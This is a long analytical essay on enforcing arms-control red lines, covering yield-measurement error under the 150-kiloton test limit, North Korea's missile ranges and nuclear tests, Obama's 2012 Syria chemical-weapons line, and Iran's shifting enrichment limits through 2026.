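If an enforcer alleges a violation whenever a test's estimated yield exceeds 150 kilotons, half of all tests at exactly the limit will prompt false accusations. Raising the threshold for an accusation reduces these errors but lets more violations through, and an enforcer who waits for near certainty will miss most tests of 250 kilotons.

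In 1987, Pentagon officials warned in testimony that violations could be missed, because a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really be as large as 300. The Office of Technology Assessment answered that a 300-kiloton test would be measured at 150 or less only once in 40 tries, and three such tests in a row only once in 64,000. Those figures are correct, but they give a violator's chance of avoiding accusation only if the enforcer accuses every country whose test is measured above 150. If the enforcer waits for a measurement above 300, a country that conducts three 300-kiloton tests has a one-in-eight chance of avoiding accusation.

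Even a cautious enforcer can make more false accusations than true ones. Suppose the target carries out 200 tests, 190 exactly at the limit and 10 at 250 kilotons. An enforcer that alleges a violation only when the estimated yield exceeds 300 kilotons will make about five false accusations and three true ones. If it lowers that threshold to 200 kilotons, it will catch seven of the ten violations but make about 40 false accusations.

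Either way, enforcement looks arbitrary to the target, because small random errors can lead the enforcer to treat two identical explosions differently. The threshold for making an accusation is also a second number alongside the 150-kiloton limit, and the target has usually not agreed to it. If the enforcer keeps this threshold secret, each accusation looks like a political choice. If the enforcer announces it, the target may treat it as the real limit. False accusations also break the promise not to punish a target that complies. Inspectors faced a related problem when they found uranium particles enriched to 83.7 percent in Iran, and AI companies face one when a test of a model's abilities gives an uncertain result.

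### Remedies for measurement error

Only better measurement reduces false accusations and missed violations at the same time. In the next table, the enforcer always sets its accusation line so that a country conducting a legal test of 150 kilotons has a 2.5 percent chance of being accused.

| Accuracy of the estimate (95 percent confidence) | Accusation line in kilotons | Illegal test of 250 kilotons missed |
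|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 300 | 70 percent |
| Factor of 1.5 | 225 | 31 percent |
| Factor of 1.3 | 195 | 3 percent |

Some of this improvement requires no new instruments. An explosion also produces waves that travel along the earth's surface and through its crust, and the random errors in yield estimates from these waves are largely independent of those from P waves. Combining n independent methods, each accurate to within a factor of K, gives an estimate accurate to within a factor of K^(1/√n). Three methods accurate to within a factor of two therefore give a combined factor of about 1.5.

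The enforcer can also judge a series of tests together. Suppose it averages the logarithms of ten readings, each accurate to within a factor of two, and makes an accusation when the average corresponds to more than about 187 kilotons. It would then make a false accusation 2.5 percent of the time if all ten tests were at the legal limit, and miss the violation less than 1 percent of the time if all ten were at 250 kilotons. But a target can hide one large test among many small ones.

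Averaging also does not remove an error that affects every reading in the same way. If the enforcer applied only half the right correction for geology, its estimates for ten legal tests would average about 250 kilotons, and it would wrongly conclude with high confidence that the limit had been broken. Calibration has to come before averaging, which is why the delay in exchanging data did so much harm.

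When better measurement isn't available, the two sides can agree on an error band. The Office of Technology Assessment compared this with speeding, where police ignore 58.7 miles an hour in a 55 zone but ticket a driver who is clearly above 65. By that standard, a violation would be considered likely only if a test measured about 180 to 190 kilotons. Agreeing on the band in advance at least makes the response predictable. The testing country cannot safely use the extra room, because random measurement error can push an estimate up as easily as down. If estimates are accurate to within a factor of two, a 185-kiloton test will be measured at above 200 about four times in ten.

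A safety margin burdens only the target state. To keep the risk of a test being measured above 150 kilotons to 2.5 percent, the target would have to limit its tests to 75 kilotons, half of what the treaty allows. The enforcer can instead set the legal limit well below the level it fears and tolerate small excesses. The continuity of yield helps here, because a test of 160 kilotons is only slightly more useful than one of 150. The limit should not, however, be set just below a yield that matters a great deal.

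A complete ban would not have removed measurement error either. Below 1 or 2 kilotons, a tester could muffle an explosion in an underground cavity and might pass it off as a small earthquake or a mining blast, so the ban could have been enforced only against explosions large enough to identify. But any identified nuclear explosion would have broken the ban, so the enforcer would not have needed to estimate its yield.

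## North Korea's missile range and nuclear tests

North Korea's opponents tried to ban its nuclear tests and any missiles that could reach the United States. Only the missile ban requires a numerical limit, on range. North Korea broke both bans. It carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, and in five months of 2017 the estimated range of its missiles rose from 6,700 to more than 13,000 kilometres. Sanctions followed, but the United States and South Korea never used force.

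### From spent fuel to the first test

The earliest line concerned plutonium, which builds up in reactor fuel. Reprocessing plants extract it chemically from the spent fuel. In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site. The rods held enough plutonium for perhaps five or six bombs, and the Clinton administration was determined to stop North Korea from reprocessing them. The administration sought UN sanctions, while the Pentagon drew up plans to bomb Yongbyon and to reinforce American troops in South Korea.

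The Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book* describes Clinton's policy as a mixture of threats and incentives, and the incentives mattered. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June, and the United States and North Korea then negotiated the Agreed Framework and signed it in October. North Korea froze its plutonium plants under inspection in return for fuel oil, two power reactors and a promise of better relations. The rods stayed in storage for eight years.

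This line was incomplete, however, because a bomb can also be made with enriched uranium. The two Koreas had renounced reprocessing and enrichment in 1991, as the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of U.S.–North Korean Missile Diplomacy* records, but the inspectors at Yongbyon were watching only the plutonium plants. In October 2002 American officials announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret enrichment programme, and in November the fuel oil shipments stopped. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, restarted its reactor and, in January 2003, withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It later claimed to have reprocessed all the rods, according to *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Development and Diplomacy*, a report written for Congress. Washington had prepared to stop reprocessing by force in 1994, but this time the Bush administration, which was about to invade Iraq, denied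 that there was a crisis and turned to talks.

Shortly before North Korea's first nuclear test on 9 October 2006, the chief American negotiator, Christopher Hill, said that the country could have a future or nuclear weapons, but not both. On the day of the test, President George W. Bush warned instead that if North Korea transferred nuclear weapons or material to anyone else, the United States would consider it "a grave threat" and hold North Korea "fully accountable".

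The new line was clear enough, but crossings would be hard to detect. In April 2008 American intelligence officials told Congress that North Korea had helped Syria build a reactor, which Israel had bombed the previous September. Much of that help came before Bush's warning, so it is debatable whether North Korea had crossed the line. In any case, Washington wanted to save a deal under which North Korea was disabling Yongbyon, and in October 2008 it removed the country from its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

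### How far is intercontinental?

On 2 January 2017, after Kim Jong Un announced that North Korea was close to testing an intercontinental missile, President-elect Donald Trump wrote on Twitter, "It won't happen!" The meaning of "it" was unclear. The NK News opinion piece *Donald Trump's red line* took this as a promise that there would be no launch, but Trump had referred to a nuclear weapon capable of reaching parts of the United States, which is much harder to achieve than a test launch.

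Arms control treaties define an intercontinental missile as one with a range above 5,500 kilometres. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* of 1979 derives this figure from the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union, which has nothing to do with Korea. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea's ICBM Presents 'Global Threat'* puts Alaska about 5,800 kilometres from North Korea and Hawaii about 7,400. Seattle is about 8,000 kilometres away and New York almost 11,000. An enforcer could have set its red line at the range needed to reach any of these places.

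North Korea fired its missiles almost straight up, so that they fell into the Sea of Japan instead of flying over Japan. Analysts then had to work out how far the same missile would go on a flatter path. Ignoring the air and the time the engines burn, a missile that can climb vertically to a height h can travel a distance of at most

2R arcsin(h/R)

where R is the radius of the earth, 6,371 kilometres. The results are too low, mainly because a missile that climbs steeply spends more of its thrust fighting gravity than it would on a normal flight. The physicist David Wright allowed for such losses. His estimates appear in Wright (2017), *North Korea Appears to Launch Missile with 6,700 km Range*, and in two later posts, *North Korean ICBM Appears Able to Reach Major US Cities* and *North Korea's Longest Missile Test Yet*.

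| Launch in 2017 | Peak height (km) | Range by the simple formula (km) | Wright's estimate (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 July, Hwasong-14 | 2,800 | 5,800 | 6,700 |
| 28 July, Hwasong-14 | 3,725 | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| 28 November, Hwasong-15 | 4,500 | 10,000 | over 13,000 |

Both methods put the range above 5,500 kilometres for all three launches. But these estimates assume that a real warhead would weigh no more than the dummy used in the test, and range depends heavily on weight. Adding 50 kilograms to a 250-kilogram load would shorten the Hwasong-14's range by about 1,600 kilometres, according to 38 North's *North Korea's Hwasong-14 ICBM* (2018). Video of the July 28 flight suggested that the dummy weighed 200 kilograms or less. For a more realistic 500-kilogram load, 38 North calculated a range of 7,500 to 8,000 kilometres, and another group of analysts put it below 6,000. The missile might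 therefore reach Chicago or fall short of Seattle, depending on the weight of its warhead, which outsiders did not know.

### Who decides that the line has been crossed?

At a press conference on 17 August 2017, South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, said North Korea would cross the red line "if it completes development" of an intercontinental missile and arms it with a nuclear warhead (Kim 2017, *Moon's N. Korean red line remark causes stir*). He added that North Korea was getting close.

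The threat behind this line was weak from the start. Moon also promised to prevent a war "no matter what", and some experts asked why he had named a line that even Washington had left undefined (Kyunghyang Shinmun's *President Moon Meets the Press on 100th Day in Office*). He insisted that only South Korea could decide on military action on the peninsula. The American line was no firmer. Mike Pompeo, then director of the CIA, had recast it as North Korea being able to "hold America and the world at risk". The Diplomat's *North Korea Has Already Crossed Moon Jae-in's Red Line* (2017) pointed out that the administration could spend more on missile defences, declare that they worked, and so treat that line as uncrossed.

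After the November launch, South Korea's defence ministry accepted that the Hwasong-15 could fly over 13,000 kilometres, far enough to reach Washington. Moon's word "completes" still allowed the government to announce that North Korea "has not yet crossed the red line", because North Korea had not proved that its warhead could survive re-entry into the atmosphere, find its target and detonate (Choi (2017), in *North Korea has not yet crossed 'red line'*).

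These doubts were genuine, because a warhead on a flatter path stays in the atmosphere longer, and steep test flights could not show whether it would survive. But only firing a live warhead across the ocean would have proved it conclusively, so North Korea could do anything short of that without crossing a red line that required such proof.

Pakistan had denied crossing the 5 percent limit, though American officials were sure that it had. In 2017, by contrast, North Korea boasted that its missile could carry a "super-heavy" nuclear warhead to anywhere on the American mainland, and the US defence secretary, Jim Mattis, agreed that it could hit "everywhere in the world", as the Arms Control Association reported. South Korea, which would have suffered most in a war, denied that North Korea had crossed the line.

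### Punishments threatened and delivered

North Korea was punished for crossing these lines, but the punishments were usually milder than the ones its opponents had threatened or hinted at.

| Line | Punishment threatened or implied | What North Korea did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing, 1994 | Sanctions, perhaps air strikes | Unloaded the rods but did not reprocess them | The Agreed Framework |
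| Testing, 2006 | "No future" with nuclear weapons | Tested | UN sanctions, then aid for disabling Yongbyon |
| Transfer, 2006 | Being held "fully accountable" | Had helped Syria, mostly before the warning | No American punishment |
| Armed intercontinental missile, 2017 | Military action | Launched three missiles of intercontinental range | UN sanctions, then summits with Trump |

Each of North Korea's six nuclear tests led to a new UN Security Council sanctions resolution, as did its long-range launches of July and November 2017. The last of these resolutions, *Resolution 2397* (2017), limited North Korea's imports of refined petroleum to 500,000 barrels a year, a quarter of the cap the Council had set three months earlier. A UN official was to notify all states when deliveries reached 75, 90 and 95 percent of the cap, and at 95 percent states had to stop deliveries.

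The resolution also said that if North Korea tested another nuclear device or launched another intercontinental missile, the Council "will take action to restrict further the export to the DPRK of petroleum". This trigger was better drafted than Moon's line. It didn't require proof that the warhead would work. It covered any missile "capable of reaching intercontinental ranges", so a steep flight counted, and any launch that contributed to developing one, so partial tests counted too.

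The weakness was in the penalty. The clause did not specify how much petroleum the Council would cut, and the cut required a new resolution, which any of the five permanent members could veto. (The Iran agreement's snapback clause worked the other way round, restoring sanctions unless the Council voted to prevent it.)

After November 2017, North Korea launched no intercontinental missile for more than four years, until 24 March 2022. The clause may have helped, but Kim was also meeting Trump for much of that time and had declared his nuclear force complete. After the 2022 launch, the United States proposed cutting the oil cap by half, then reduced the proposed cut to a quarter after other members worried about the effect on ordinary North Koreans. Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2022) describes the negotiations, in which China and Russia preferred a statement and argued that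 more sanctions would not reduce tensions and would harm civilians.

On 26 May 2022, a day after another intercontinental launch, thirteen members of the Security Council voted for an American draft resolution imposing new sanctions, but China and Russia vetoed it. This was the first serious split among the permanent members over sanctions on North Korea, according to Fox 29's *China and Russia veto new UN sanctions on North Korea* (2022). The two governments objected to the punishment, and measurement had little to do with their vetoes. Afterwards they only had to explain the vetoes to the General Assembly. In 2024 Russia also vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the existing sanctions.

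### Poorly drawn lines or the cost of war

The lack of force in 2017 fits fairly well with the explanation that the lines were too vague or too easy to reinterpret. But that explanation does not fit the nuclear tests, which were unmistakable. American officials confirmed the October 2006 explosion as a nuclear test within a week, even though its yield was less than one kiloton. No military action followed that test or any of the five after it.

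The other explanation is how dangerous a war would be. About twenty million people live in and around Seoul, within reach of North Korean artillery. The letter *A dangerous acquiescence* calls the city a "hostage" even without North Korean nuclear weapons, and predicts that an American attack would provoke China. In May 1994 American commanders told Clinton that the first ninety days of a war could kill or wound about 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops.

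North Korea's artillery already threatened Seoul in 1994, when Washington prepared to strike, and it still did in 2003, when North Korea went further and Washington did much less. The danger to Seoul therefore can't explain the difference. The war in Iraq probably explains part of it, along with the Bush administration's reluctance to state a line at all. A strike had also become less useful. In 1994, bombs could have buried most of North Korea's plutonium at a known site, but by late 2003 the fuel rods were gone and nobody outside the country knew where the plutonium was. It is also unclear whether Clinton would have gone to war in 1994, because a deal meant he never had to decide.

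The damage a war would do seems to better explain why no attack came, especially once North Korea had bombs to retaliate with. Clearer lines would probably not have changed that, whatever the unpunished crossings did to American credibility elsewhere. Clearer lines did make sanctions, the milder punishment, more dependable. The UN Security Council imposed them after every nuclear test for as long as its permanent members agreed.

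### The position in late 2026

On 25 November 2026 Kim toured two plants that make nuclear material, one newly opened and the other expanding, and called North Korea's growing arsenal "an irreversible reality" (Associated Press' *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026)). Satellite images show a large new building going up beside the main reactor at Yongbyon (Zwirko's *North Korea starts large new construction project at Yongbyon nuclear complex* (2026)). Six days after the tour, Kim was in China on his first state visit there. O'Carroll's *In China, Kim Jong Un showed he can strengthen ties without sacrificing nukes* (2026) interprets the visit as a sign that he can expand the arsenal and keep both of his great-power patrons. Trump has put the arsenal at 57 weapons, and some experts put it above 100.

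South Korea has largely stopped insisting that North Korea disarm first, as its unification minister acknowledged in July (Park, *Seoul shifts from denuclearization-first to peace-first on NK, minister says*, 2026). President Lee Jae Myung wants North Korea to stop, then reduce, then dismantle its nuclear programme, because waiting for complete disarmament would let the arsenal keep growing (Associated Press, *President Lee plans to call for phased denuclearization of N. Korea*, 2026). In September he urged Washington to trade sanctions relief for a freeze, saying the sanctions were "not particularly effective anyway" (AsiaOne, *South Korea's Lee urges US to ease North Korea sanctions*, 2026).

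The United States still officially demands denuclearisation. But the Trump administration has considered talks that would not explicitly require it, possibly in exchange for limits on nuclear and missile tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV in *Kim Jong Un ignores Trump's 'outreach'* (2026). Kim has not accepted Trump's offers to meet. In August Trump scaled back a large military exercise with South Korea, but North Korea dismissed the gesture and carried out three more rounds of weapons launches within about a month.

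*A dangerous acquiescence* had objected to an earlier proposal of this kind, under which North Korea would give up its intercontinental missiles and keep its bombs. Such a deal would protect American cities but leave South Korea and Japan exposed, and might push them to build nuclear weapons of their own. The letter also conceded that inspectors could never be sure of complete disarmament, since the plutonium for tens of weapons would fit under a dining table. A limit on tests would be much easier to check, because seismic stations and radars can detect explosions and launches from abroad. A freeze on production would require inspectors inside the enrichment plants, and North Korea has not disclosed the locations of the two that Kim toured.

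## Syria's chemical weapons and the American red line of 2012

Poison gas was Schelling's best example of a limit that holds because it bans all use. In August 2012, in the second year of Syria's civil war, President Barack Obama drew a red line around the country's chemical weapons, but his wording seemed to allow some use. A year and a day later, Syrian government forces fired rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, into suburbs of Damascus and killed hundreds of people. Obama did not strike, and Syria instead agreed to give up its chemical weapons and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, so people still argue about whether the red line failed.

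### What Obama said

On 20 August 2012 a reporter asked Obama whether he might use the military to keep Syria's chemical weapons safe. According to the White House transcript, he replied that the red line was "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", and added, "That would change my calculus."

A "whole bunch" is not a specific amount, so nobody could tell whether a single sarin shell would cross the line. The line also covered moving the weapons, which a government might do simply to keep them away from rebels. The threatened consequence was a change in President Obama's reasoning, which Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, could not observe.

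A moment later Obama put it differently, promising "enormous consequences" for "movement on the chemical weapons front or the use of chemical weapons". This version mentioned no amount and sounded much more like a threat of war. Obama did not promise in either version to leave Assad alone if he complied, and in the same answer he said that Assad "needs to step down", so Assad had little reason to expect any reward for holding back.

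International law already had a simpler line, the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on any use. Nearly every country had joined the convention, though Syria had not. Obama appealed to this ban in September 2013, telling reporters in Stockholm, "I didn't set a red line. The world set a red line" (SermonAudio's *Obama's Surprise Press Conference Statement*). He was right about the ban, but the line he first stated in 2012 was looser than the treaty's.

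### The small attacks of early 2013

Reports of gas attacks came from Homs in December 2012 and from Aleppo and Damascus in March 2013. On 25 April the White House told Congress that American intelligence agencies believed, "with varying degrees of confidence", that Assad's forces had used sarin on a small scale. Officials nevertheless "edged away" from declaring that Syria had crossed the line, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House suspects Syria used chemical weapons, seeks inquiry* (2013).

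In the White House's *Background Conference Call by White House Official on Syria*, an official said the evidence included samples from victims' bodies, but the chain of custody was unclear, so the government could not confirm how those people had been exposed. The official wanted an "airtight" case because of America's history with intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, an allusion to the false reports that preceded the invasion of Iraq. The official also restated the red line as the use of chemical weapons or their transfer to terrorists, omitting the phrase "a whole bunch" from Obama's 2012 statement.

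Small attacks therefore helped Assad because they gave Washington less reason to go to war and left less evidence than large ones. The lack of evidence created a difficulty similar to that with nuclear tests near 150 kilotons, but in Syria Washington was unsure who had released the gas and how, as well as how much.

Reporters on the April call asked whether Assad might go further while Washington gathered proof. The official replied that the United States would be watching him very carefully. On 13 June the administration announced that it now had high confidence in its assessment. Rhodes said in *Statement by Deputy National Security Advisor for Strategic Communications Ben Rhodes* that Syria had used chemical weapons several times in the past year, killing an estimated 100 to 150 people in a war that had killed more than 90,000. He named four attacks in the White House's *On-the-Record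 Conference Call by Deputy National Security Advisor for Strategic Communications*. Two of them, on 14 and 23 May, came after the April announcement.

The United States responded with military support for the rebels, which Rhodes would not describe in detail. The administration had made no decision to impose a no-fly zone, which he said would bring "great and open-ended costs". The support looks like a graduated response, with a small penalty for small violations, but it probably did little to deter Assad. The administration already wanted him gone and had been increasing its aid to the rebels, so he had little reason to think that the aid would shrink if he stopped using gas.

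### The attack on Ghouta

Early on 21 August 2013, sarin rockets hit rebel-held suburbs in Ghouta, the belt of farmland around Damascus. Three hospitals took in about 3,600 patients with symptoms of nerve agent poisoning in less than three hours, according to the White House's *Government Assessment of the Syrian Government's Use of Chemical Weapons*. That assessment and Human Rights Watch's *Syria* (2013) both found that government forces were probably responsible.

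Estimates of the death toll varied by a factor of five. The figures below come from AP's *Wide range of death tolls in alleged Syria gassing* and the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. toll for Syria higher than others'*.

| Who counted | Deaths | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Syrian National Coalition (opposition) | at least 1,460 | Reports from clinics, with a list of 395 names |
| United States | 1,429, including 426 children | Intelligence, medical staff, videos and social media; exact method secret |
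| Syrian Observatory for Human Rights | 502 | Victims identified by name |
| Doctors Without Borders | 355 | Doctors at three clinics |
| Britain | at least 350 | Intelligence |
| France | at least 281 | Deaths confirmed from videos |

The lower figures are mostly minimums, covering only the victims that someone could name, film or treat. French experts also had models consistent with up to 1,500 deaths. The American number may therefore be about right, though the analyst Anthony Cordesman called it "absurdly over-precise".

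The death count mattered because the administration was using the scale of the attack to justify a stronger response. A senior official said the earlier attacks, with their 100 to 150 casualties, had led to aid for the rebels, whereas Ghouta was "a much larger scale of use". Ghouta had killed about ten times as many people in one morning as all the earlier attacks together by the American figure, but about twice as many by the French minimum. An enforcer that ties its punishment to an amount may have to defend its measurement of that amount, even when nobody seriously doubts that the target broke the rule.

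### From air strikes to disarmament

Obama decided on a limited missile strike. On 29 August the British House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against taking part. Two days later Obama announced that he would first ask Congress for approval, although he believed he could act without it. Congress seemed unlikely to approve the strike.

On 9 September a reporter asked Secretary of State John Kerry whether Assad could do anything to avoid an attack. Kerry replied that Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but was not about to. Russia proposed almost exactly that the same day, and Syria accepted. By 14 September Washington and Moscow had agreed on a timetable and Syria had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. On 27 September the UN Security Council passed a resolution making the plan binding. The Council also threatened measures if Syria failed to comply, but imposing them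 would need another vote, which Russia could veto.

The last of the declared chemicals left Syria in June 2014. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, has since verified that all of these chemicals and the 27 production facilities Syria declared were destroyed, according to its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

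This was compellence, and the demand was much better defined than the one in 2012. Assad had to give up all his chemical weapons by fixed dates, and in return he could expect the United States not to attack him over Ghouta. The offer set aside the demand that he leave power, and Russia had an interest in both sides keeping to the deal.

### The chlorine problem

In April 2014, before the removal was complete, reports emerged that helicopters had dropped barrels of chlorine on villages in northern Syria. The disarmament plan had left chlorine in the country because it is an ordinary industrial chemical used to purify drinking water.

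The Chemical Weapons Convention counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted use, in a type and quantity suited to that use. Chlorine is therefore legal at a waterworks but not in a barrel bomb. This definition closes a loophole but makes the ban harder to enforce, because inspectors can't remove all the chlorine from a country that needs it for clean water, as they can with declared sarin.

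Chlorine is also far less deadly than sarin, and many of the attacks killed few people or none. In May 2015 Obama told reporters that chlorine had not historically been listed as a chemical weapon, though using it as one could be prohibited. The law was clearer, since the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids attacks with any toxic gas, listed or not. The Security Council had condemned the use of chlorine as a weapon that March and threatened measures if it continued. When Western governments proposed sanctions in February 2017, Russia and China vetoed them.

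The Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin counted 336 chemical attacks in the war by early 2019 and attributed about 98 percent of them to the government. Roughly nine in ten of the attacks came after Ghouta, and most of those used chlorine. The OPCW's fact-finding mission, which examined fewer incidents and demanded more evidence, found use or likely use in about twenty cases, most of them involving chlorine. Both counts show that Syria went on using gas after joining the treaty.

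### Khan Shaykhun, Douma and the missile strikes

Syria had also kept some sarin, or the means to make it. In April 2017 its forces used sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun and killed about 90 people. Three days later President Donald Trump ordered 59 cruise missiles fired at the air base the attack had come from. In April 2018 a chlorine attack on Douma, in Ghouta, killed more than 40 people, and the United States, Britain and France hit three sites connected with the chemical programme. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) recounts both attacks and the American strikes that followed.

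The attack on Khan Shaykhun killed fewer people than the attacks that Obama answered with aid in June 2013, so the number of victims does not explain why Trump used force and Obama did not. The strikes also showed that an enforcer could punish Syria with one night of missile fire without starting a wider war. In the erosion model's terms, the punishment was more divisible than it had seemed in 2013.

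The first strike did little to deter further attacks. Chlorine attacks continued, and the Douma attack came only a year later. Reports of gas attacks became much rarer after the second strike, but by then the government had retaken most of the large rebel areas and had less use for gas. Even after these two strikes, the United States did not strike when it concluded that Syria had used chlorine again in May 2019.

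### What inspectors have found since Assad fell

The OPCW never accepted Syria's declaration as complete. Since 2014 it has raised 26 issues with the declaration, of which 19 were still open in January 2026. By then the OPCW also had information about more than 100 sites, beyond the 26 Syria had declared, that may have been involved in Syria's chemical weapons programme.

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors visit suspected sites. In May 2026 they found a hidden cache of more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, along with ingredients for sarin, according to Abdulghany's *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, which calls Syria's 2013 declaration "a deliberate fraud". The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta (United Nations' *'Momentous Discovery'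 Marks 'Major Leap Forward' in Accountability for Syria's Chemical Weapons*). Some of the bombs matched those dropped on Khan Shaykhun, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*.

Inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs in August (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). Syria announced the destruction of a first chemical missile on 26 November (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026). The total amount Assad hid is still unknown, and Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, doubts that the country can ever produce a completely accurate declaration.

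### Did the threat fail?

Those who think the red line failed can point to the order of events. Assad's forces used a little sarin, saw no serious response, used a little more, and then gassed the suburbs of Damascus. After Obama held back from military strikes, they carried out hundreds more chemical attacks and kept enough of the old programme to use sarin again. The threat did not stop the attacks it was meant to deter, whether or not American credibility suffered elsewhere.

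It is less certain that the weak response in June caused the Ghouta attack. American intelligence thought Assad's commanders may have turned to gas partly out of frustration, because nearly all their conventional weapons had failed to clear those suburbs. They might have used gas even after a tougher response.

Defenders of Obama's policy point to the 1,300 tonnes of declared chemical weapons that Syria gave up. The planned strike would not have destroyed them, because bombing a chemical depot can spread the poison, and Kerry had promised an "unbelievably small" operation. Obama had also worried in 2012 about the weapons "falling into the hands of the wrong people". The declared stocks were already gone when the Islamic State overran much of eastern Syria in 2014 and when the government collapsed ten years later. Israel bombed known chemical sites after Assad's fall, but inspectors still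 found dozens of munitions in 2026, which suggests that air strikes can miss a lot.

The American threat of force was probably a major reason Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons. Syria had stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention for two decades, then joined within weeks of the Ghouta attack, while American warships were in range. Russia may have had its own reasons to want the weapons gone, and the threat looked weaker each day that Congress hesitated, but it is hard to see why Assad would have given them up without the threat.

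The red line failed to deter Assad from using chemical weapons, but it later helped to disarm him. The case for Obama's decision not to strike in September 2013 seems stronger than the case against it, since the experience of 2017 suggests that a limited strike would have left Assad with most of his chemicals and still willing to use gas. Obama's handling of the months before the Ghouta attack is harder to defend.

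### How much did the vague amount matter?

Assad's early attacks were small, as one would expect if he were trying to stay below Obama's "whole bunch". But American intelligence believed he was using gas to break local stalemates, and small attacks may have been enough to do that. No public evidence shows that he paid attention to Obama's exact words.

By April 2013, the official American line had changed from a vague amount of chemical weapons use to any use, which is as salient as a limit can be. In June the administration announced that Syria had crossed it, but still based its response on the scale of the attacks. It did so because Obama was reluctant to enter another war in the Middle East, and a hundred deaths by gas among 90,000 others did not change that. His reluctance therefore explains more of the case than the vagueness of his original wording.

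The attacks could still vary continuously in size. Gas can be used in small doses, each hard to prove and easy to treat as minor. A firm response to the first confirmed attack would have required the principle that even one is too many. The wording "any use" states that principle, while "a whole bunch" undercuts it.

Chlorine shows another limit of Schelling's argument for "none". Even under a total ban, someone must decide what counts as a chemical weapon, and poisons range by degrees from tear gas to sarin. The convention settled this in law by banning the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. In practice, governments reacted much less to chlorine than to sarin, and Assad's forces could keep using the weaker gas for years with few consequences.

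## Iran's enrichment and the lines that moved with it, 2003 to 2026

Israel and the United States have drawn about ten red lines around Iran's nuclear programme since 2003, whereas the United States had only one to enforce in Syria. For most of that time, when Iran crossed one, they drew a new one closer to the bomb. They attacked Iran in June 2025 and again in February 2026, but neither attack followed a rise in its enrichment level, which had stood at 60 percent since 2021.

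### Ten lines in twenty-three years

*Thin Red Lines* (Guzansky 2013) lists five red lines that Israel drew in the decade after 2003. The table adds the American red lines and continues to 2026. The earliest lines concern know-how and uranium conversion, the chemical step that turns uranium into the gas that centrifuges spin.

| Date | Who drew it | What Iran must not do, or must do | Quantity | What Iran did |
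|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Israel | Master enrichment technology | None; know-how | Mastered it within about three years |
| 2004–05 | United States, with Britain, France and Germany | Convert uranium | Zero | Suspended conversion in late 2004, resumed in August 2005 |
| 2005–06 | Israel and the United States | Enrich at all | Zero | Enriched to about 3.5 percent in April 2006 |
| After 2006 | Israel | Run more than a limited number of centrifuges | Number of machines | Had about 3,000 by late 2007 and kept adding more |
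| 2011–12 | Israel | Enter a "zone of immunity" from Israeli bombs | Share of the programme out of reach | Began enriching at Fordow, inside a mountain |
| 2012 | United States | Become "a nuclear Iran" | None | Built no bomb |
| September 2012 | Israel | Finish the second stage of enrichment | About 240 to 250 kg at 20 percent | Stayed under, while adding centrifuges |
| 2021 | United States | Get "too close for comfort" | Breakout time, loosely | Enriched to 60 percent and built up a stock |
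| 2025 | United States | Enrich at all | Zero | Refused to stop |
| 2026 | United States | Give up its enriched uranium and halt enrichment | The whole stock; years of halt | Kept the stock and shut inspectors out |

Israel didn't specify a punishment for crossing its lines, and each time Iran crossed or got around one, Israel drew another. Guzansky concludes that this damaged Israel's credibility. He also suspects that Israel drew the lines partly to alarm Washington and Europe into tougher action, and that this worked rather well. An enforcer with that aim can gain even from a crossing, because it provides new grounds for alarm. But the target then has less reason to treat the next line as a real limit.

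Two of the failures fit poorly with Schelling's argument that "none" is easier to hold than "some". In 2005 and 2006 the demand was clearly for no conversion and no enrichment at all, and Iran went ahead with both. The UN Security Council ordered a halt and imposed sanctions, but nobody used force. Iran claimed a right to make its own reactor fuel, the United States was fighting in Iraq, and the first few grams of low-enriched uranium hardly seemed worth another war.

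### Netanyahu's drawing of 2012

On 27 September 2012 Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, told the UN General Assembly that "red lines don't lead to war; red lines prevent war." He held up a cartoon of a bomb with marks at 70 and 90 percent. He said Iran had finished the first stage, making low-enriched uranium, and was well into the second, making medium-enriched uranium. He expected it to finish the second stage by the following spring or summer, and then to need only months, perhaps weeks, to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. He drew a red line across the cartoon just below the 90 percent mark.

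Some viewers took the 90 for an enrichment level, but Netanyahu meant 90 percent of the way to a bomb. The cartoon was more accurate than it looked, because his two figures are close to the actual shares of separative work. Enriching uranium to 5 percent takes 71 percent of the work needed to reach weapons grade, and enriching it to 20 percent takes 90 percent.

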